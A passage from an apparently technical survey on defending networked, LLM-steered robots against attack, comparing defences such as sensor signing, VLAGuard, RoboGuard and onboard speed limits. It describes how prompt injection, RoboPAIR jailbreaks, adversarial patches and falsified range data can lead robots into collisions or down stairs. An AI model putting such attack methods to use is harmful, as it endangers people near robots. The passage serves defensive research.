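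Sequence numbers don't expose a delay, because a late message still carries the next number. Messages can also be delayed without an attacker. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) explains that DDS, in its reliable mode, stores unacknowledged messages during a wireless outage and sends them all at once when the link recovers. If a robot publishes five readings a second, a four-second outage could leave the edge server with 20 old readings, all genuine and in the right order. In best-effort mode, DDS doesn't resend lost messages.

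Timestamps solve this if the clocks on the robot and the edge server agree. The edge server can discard old readings, and the robot can refuse a command based on an old picture. But the age limit has to allow for ordinary delay. If a reply normally takes 1.7 seconds and the robot accepts pictures up to 2 seconds old, an attacker can add 0.3 seconds unnoticed. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in that time.

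### Signing data at the sensor

Link protection covers data only once software has encrypted it, so an intruder on the robot can change a reading before then. A sensor with its own key could sign each reading together with a sequence number and the time. If the delivery robot's floor sensor signed a reading of 1.6 metres, an intruder who changed it to 0.4 metres could not produce a valid signature for the new value.

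The signature covers only the original data. A program that shrinks a picture, or reduces 360 distances to eight labels, produces new data that the signature doesn't match. A machine the attacker doesn't control therefore has to check the signature before that step. Signing a range reading takes little computation, but signing video, as in the car that Jha and colleagues studied, takes more.

None of the attack experiments tested sensor signing. Signing would also not protect against an attacker who sends false laser echoes to the sensor, because the sensor would sign the false distance.

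### Comparing sensors

A second sensor can expose a false reading that has a valid signature. The edge server could compare the floor reading with the camera picture, or the reported position with the distance the wheels have turned. The comparison is more useful if the two measurements arrive by separate routes, as with the fixed camera in Nagaraja and colleagues' design. Yin and Zhang suggest checking a robot's intended actions against overhead cameras or other robots nearby, but they have not tested this.

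Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking. A laser can pass through a glass door that an ultrasonic sensor detects. If the robot always acts on the more cautious reading, it avoids the door, but an attacker can stop the robot by faking one obstacle. With three independent sensors, the robot could go by the majority and tolerate one false reading. Extra sensors add weight and use power, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* notes that four-legged robots have little room for more of either.

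### Limits on change over time

A program can also compare each reading with the one before. Suppose the distance ahead falls from 3.5 metres to 0.3 in a tenth of a second. The implied speed of approach is:

(3.5 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 32 metres per second

That is about 115 kilometres an hour. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and a person runs towards it at 3 metres per second, the distance should shrink at no more than 3.5 metres per second, or 0.35 metres between readings. A program with that limit would flag the change.

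A flagged reading can still be true. Someone who steps in front of the robot from the side causes the same sudden drop, so the robot should slow down and measure again rather than ignore the reading. The problem is worse for the delivery robot's floor sensor. Its true reading jumps from 0.4 to 1.6 metres as the beam crosses the top step, so a program that discarded sudden changes would discard the warning about the stairs.

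An attacker can also stay within the limit on how fast the reading may change. At 3.5 metres per second, they could lower the distance from 3.5 metres to 0.3 in less than a second. RoboTack's small, steady errors worked in a similar way. To hide the stairs, the attacker only has to keep sending 0.4 metres. That reading never changes, so only other evidence can expose it, such as a map that places a staircase there.

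### Training a model to resist patches

Another defence against adversarial patches is to retrain the model. Yin and Zhang did this in VLAGuard to counter their own patch, which works by capturing the model's attention.

They started with two copies of the OpenVLA model. The teacher copy stayed fixed and received clean images, while the student copy received the same images with a patch added. Training adjusted the student's image encoder until its attention fell on the same parts of the scene as the teacher's and moved in the same way from one step to the next. Training also kept the encoder's output close to the teacher's to preserve the student's ordinary skills.

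The retrained model runs as fast as the original. This is an advantage because, as Li and colleagues point out, a safety measure that adds delay can make even a correct decision useless.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that failed. The older defence also retrains the encoder but doesn't specifically protect attention.

| Test | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, older defence | Patch, VLAGuard's defence |
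|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 23.2% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 25.9% |
| Physical arm | 28.4% | 77.0% | 59.4% | 32.6% |

In simulation, the attacker had full access to the retrained model and computed a new patch against it, which makes the result more convincing. The defence barely harmed ordinary performance, with 23.3% of tasks failing when there was no patch. When Yin and Zhang left out the attention-alignment part of the training, failures under attack rose to 87.5%.

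On the physical arm, the defence nearly restored normal performance. With 500 trials in each condition, the remaining gap of about four percentage points could be due to chance. It is less clear how hard the physical test was, because Yin and Zhang describe the defended arm as facing the same attack as the undefended one but don't specify whether they computed a new patch before printing it. They also ran no physical trials of the retrained model without a patch.

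All the tests used patches that cover a small part of the view. The defence might not work against a pattern that an attacker on the link spreads across the whole frame. It also can't help if the attacker replaces the frame, because the model would focus on the relevant parts of a scene that isn't the one in front of the robot.

### Checking each movement against the laser scan

A builder can also check the model's commands before the robot carries them out. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combined three defences on a robot that GPT-4o steers towards a target. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* used the same task.

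A structured prompt keeps the operator's instruction, the camera image and the laser map apart. It warns that the instruction may come from an attacker, and the model has to state whether it thinks so. A memory supplies the previous commands and their results. Finally, an ordinary program checks every forward movement against the laser scan:

*l*(*θ*) − |*d*| ≥ *s* for every direction *θ* from −*r* to *r*

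Here *l*(*θ*) is the measured distance in direction *θ*, *d* is the length of the movement, *s* is the safety distance, and *r* sets how far to each side the program checks. If a wall is 1 metre away and the model commands a 2-metre movement, the result is −1, so the program rejects it. The model may try again three times before the mission ends. The program always accepts turns and stops.

Zhang and colleagues measured success with a score they call the mission-oriented exploration rate. A completed run scores 1. A run that times out scores 0.6 times the share of allowed steps the robot used, and an interrupted run scores 0.3 times that share. The final score is the average over all runs.

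This score is hard to interpret. A robot that always used every step and never reached its target would score 0.6, more than any result in the table below. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the missions succeeded.

The obvious attack was an instruction to drive into an obstacle, and the disguised one was an instruction to turn aside when the robot saw its target. In simulation, the robot scored 0.50 without an attack.

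| Attack | Simulation, no defence | Simulation, defended | Physical robot, no defence | Physical robot, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Disguised | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Even with the defences on, the model flagged only 30% of the obvious attacks and 32% of the disguised ones, though over 90% of the instructions it flagged were real attacks. The robot nevertheless recovered fully from the obvious attack in simulation. The distance check may explain this, since it blocks a collision even when the model doesn't flag the attack. The check wouldn't block the disguised attack, which makes the robot turn. The published results only compare having all the defences on with having none, so they can't confirm this explanation.

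Zhang and colleagues also report overall improvements of 30.8% and 325%, but these are averages of relative changes in very different measures. With moving obstacles, for example, the detection rate rose from 2% to 44%, which counts as an improvement of 2,100%. The scores for each attack are more informative. The physical tests used a Pioneer robot in a single fixed layout with foam blocks as obstacles. In these tests, the defences added less than 0.1 seconds to each reply, compared with 1 to 1.6 seconds in simulation.

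Their threat model includes a replaced camera feed, but every attack they ran changed only the instruction, and they assume that the sensor data has not been falsified. The distance check depends on this assumption. If an attacker changed the wall's distance from 1 metre to 3.5, the formula would give 1.5 metres, and the program would allow the movement with a safety distance of half a metre. At the stairs, the attacker might not need to change the scan, because a laser that scans horizontally passes over descending steps and detects only open space.

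### RoboGuard

A distance check can't detect that a robot is about to block an emergency exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail called RoboGuard that can apply rules against such actions. It uses a second language model, which receives the safety rules, the robot's possible actions and a map of nearby objects and regions. The model is never given the user's request, so a hostile prompt can't influence it directly.

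The second model works through each rule and turns it into constraints for the current map. It writes them in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or never. If the map contains a person, one constraint might be:

G(¬goto(person_1))

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never drive to that person. Another constraint might let the robot enter a doorway only if it later leaves. Ordinary software then checks the planned actions against the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks one with behaviour that satisfies them all.

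Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful request, such as hitting a person, each in ten wordings and three simulated environments. RoboPAIR's prompts led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate was 2.5% when the attacker could adapt the prompts to RoboGuard's responses, and 5.2% when the attacker could also see its constraints and the map. The headline claim of under 2.5% therefore applies to attackers who prepared their prompts without access to RoboGuard. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks.

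In the simulated office building, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the second model had to write constraints without first reasoning through the rules.

On a physical Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and with none when RoboGuard was on. With only 35 requests, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate with RoboGuard on extends to about 10%.

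RoboGuard's tests did not include falsified sensor data either. Some attackers could read its map, but none could change it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would lead to wrong constraints, and leave attacks on perception to other defences.

In one of their demonstrations, they told the Jackal to find and collide with a person. At first the map contained no person, so RoboGuard had no constraint to apply and let the robot explore. It blocked the robot only after the sensors had detected someone and the software had added them to the map. An attacker who kept deleting that person from the telemetry could prevent the constraint from appearing. Likewise, RoboGuard could approve a plan to drive straight on if an attacker deleted the stairs from the delivery robot's map.

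The success rates of RoboGuard and the 2025 framework aren't comparable, because their tests used different attacks and measured different outcomes. RoboGuard can enforce a wider range of rules, but each check needs another language-model call of about 4,300 tokens. The RoboGuard tests used GPT-4o, which runs in the cloud, so the connection to it needs protection too. If either system runs on the edge server, an attacker on the robot-edge link could still replace a command after the check.

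### Limits on the robot itself

The robot's own controller can limit its speed and stop it for obstacles and drops without the cloud. If an attacker forges a command to drive at 3 metres per second and the controller's limit is 0.5 metres per second, the robot drives at 0.5.

Stopping for an obstacle or a drop works only if the robot is slow enough. A robot travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs this much room:

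stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs about 18 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second and 60 centimetres from 1 metre per second. If the sensor detects the edge 30 centimetres ahead of the wheels, the robot stops in time at the lower speed but goes over at the higher one. Remote commands should therefore never be able to raise the speed limit.

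These measures assume that the attacker doesn't control the robot's low-level software. An intruder with full access, which the Unitree flaws allowed, might switch the limits off unless they run on separate hardware. The limits also don't prevent harm that involves no collision or fall, such as the robot blocking an exit. And anyone who can make the sensor detect a false obstacle can stop the robot.

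### When the link fails

A robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses its link. The edge server can send it a short signed message several times a second, and the robot can switch to a fallback if none arrives within a set time. With a one-second limit, a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel half a metre before braking.

Stopping is the simplest fallback. The robot could also slow down, return to its dock using an onboard map, or keep going with the kind of onboard correction that Yang and colleagues tested on simulated bad networks.

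A short time limit also makes the robot stop for ordinary gaps in Wi-Fi. If this happens 20 times a day and someone needs three minutes to restart the robot each time, it loses an hour of work a day. Resuming automatically avoids most of this delay, but an attacker can still keep the robot where it is by jamming the signal. The fallback prevents a fall down the stairs but makes the robot easier to disable, which may be enough for a thief who wants the parcel.

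*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* warns that an emergency stop can itself be dangerous for a legged robot, because stopping in mid-stride can cause an uncontrolled fall. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A safer fallback is to finish the step and lower the body to the ground. The survey also claims that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make such a robot fall on stairs, but this applies only if its balance commands are sent over the link.

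### Tested and untested combinations

In the table below, "tested" means researchers ran that kind of attack, or an equivalent fault, against the defence. "Argued" means the answer follows from how the defence works, and "unknown" means neither testing nor reasoning settles it. The columns for the 2025 framework and RoboGuard are based on the assumption that both run on the edge server.

Only four of the 48 cells record a test, and none of these tests involves false range readings. Three involve a patch or a typed instruction, and the fourth is Yang and colleagues' simulation of bad networks.

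| Attack | Authenticated link | Sensor checks | VLAGuard's training | 2025 framework | RoboGuard | Onboard limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range reading changed on the link | Argued: helps | Argued: helps partly | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: helps |
| Range sensor deceived directly | Argued: no help | Argued: helps partly | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: helps if another sensor triggers the stop |
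| Adversarial patch in the scene | Argued: no help | Argued: helps partly | Tested: helps | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: helps partly |
| Camera image altered on the link | Argued: helps | Argued: helps partly | Unknown | Argued: helps partly | Argued: no help if the map is wrong | Argued: helps partly |
| Instruction on a sign | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Unknown | Argued: helps partly | Argued: helps if the map stays accurate | Argued: helps partly |
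| Instruction typed by a user | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Unknown | Tested: helps partly | Tested: helps | Argued: helps partly |
| Command replaced or replayed on the link | Argued: helps | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: helps partly |
| Link delayed or cut | Argued: timestamps expose delay | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Argued: no help | Tested: helps partly |
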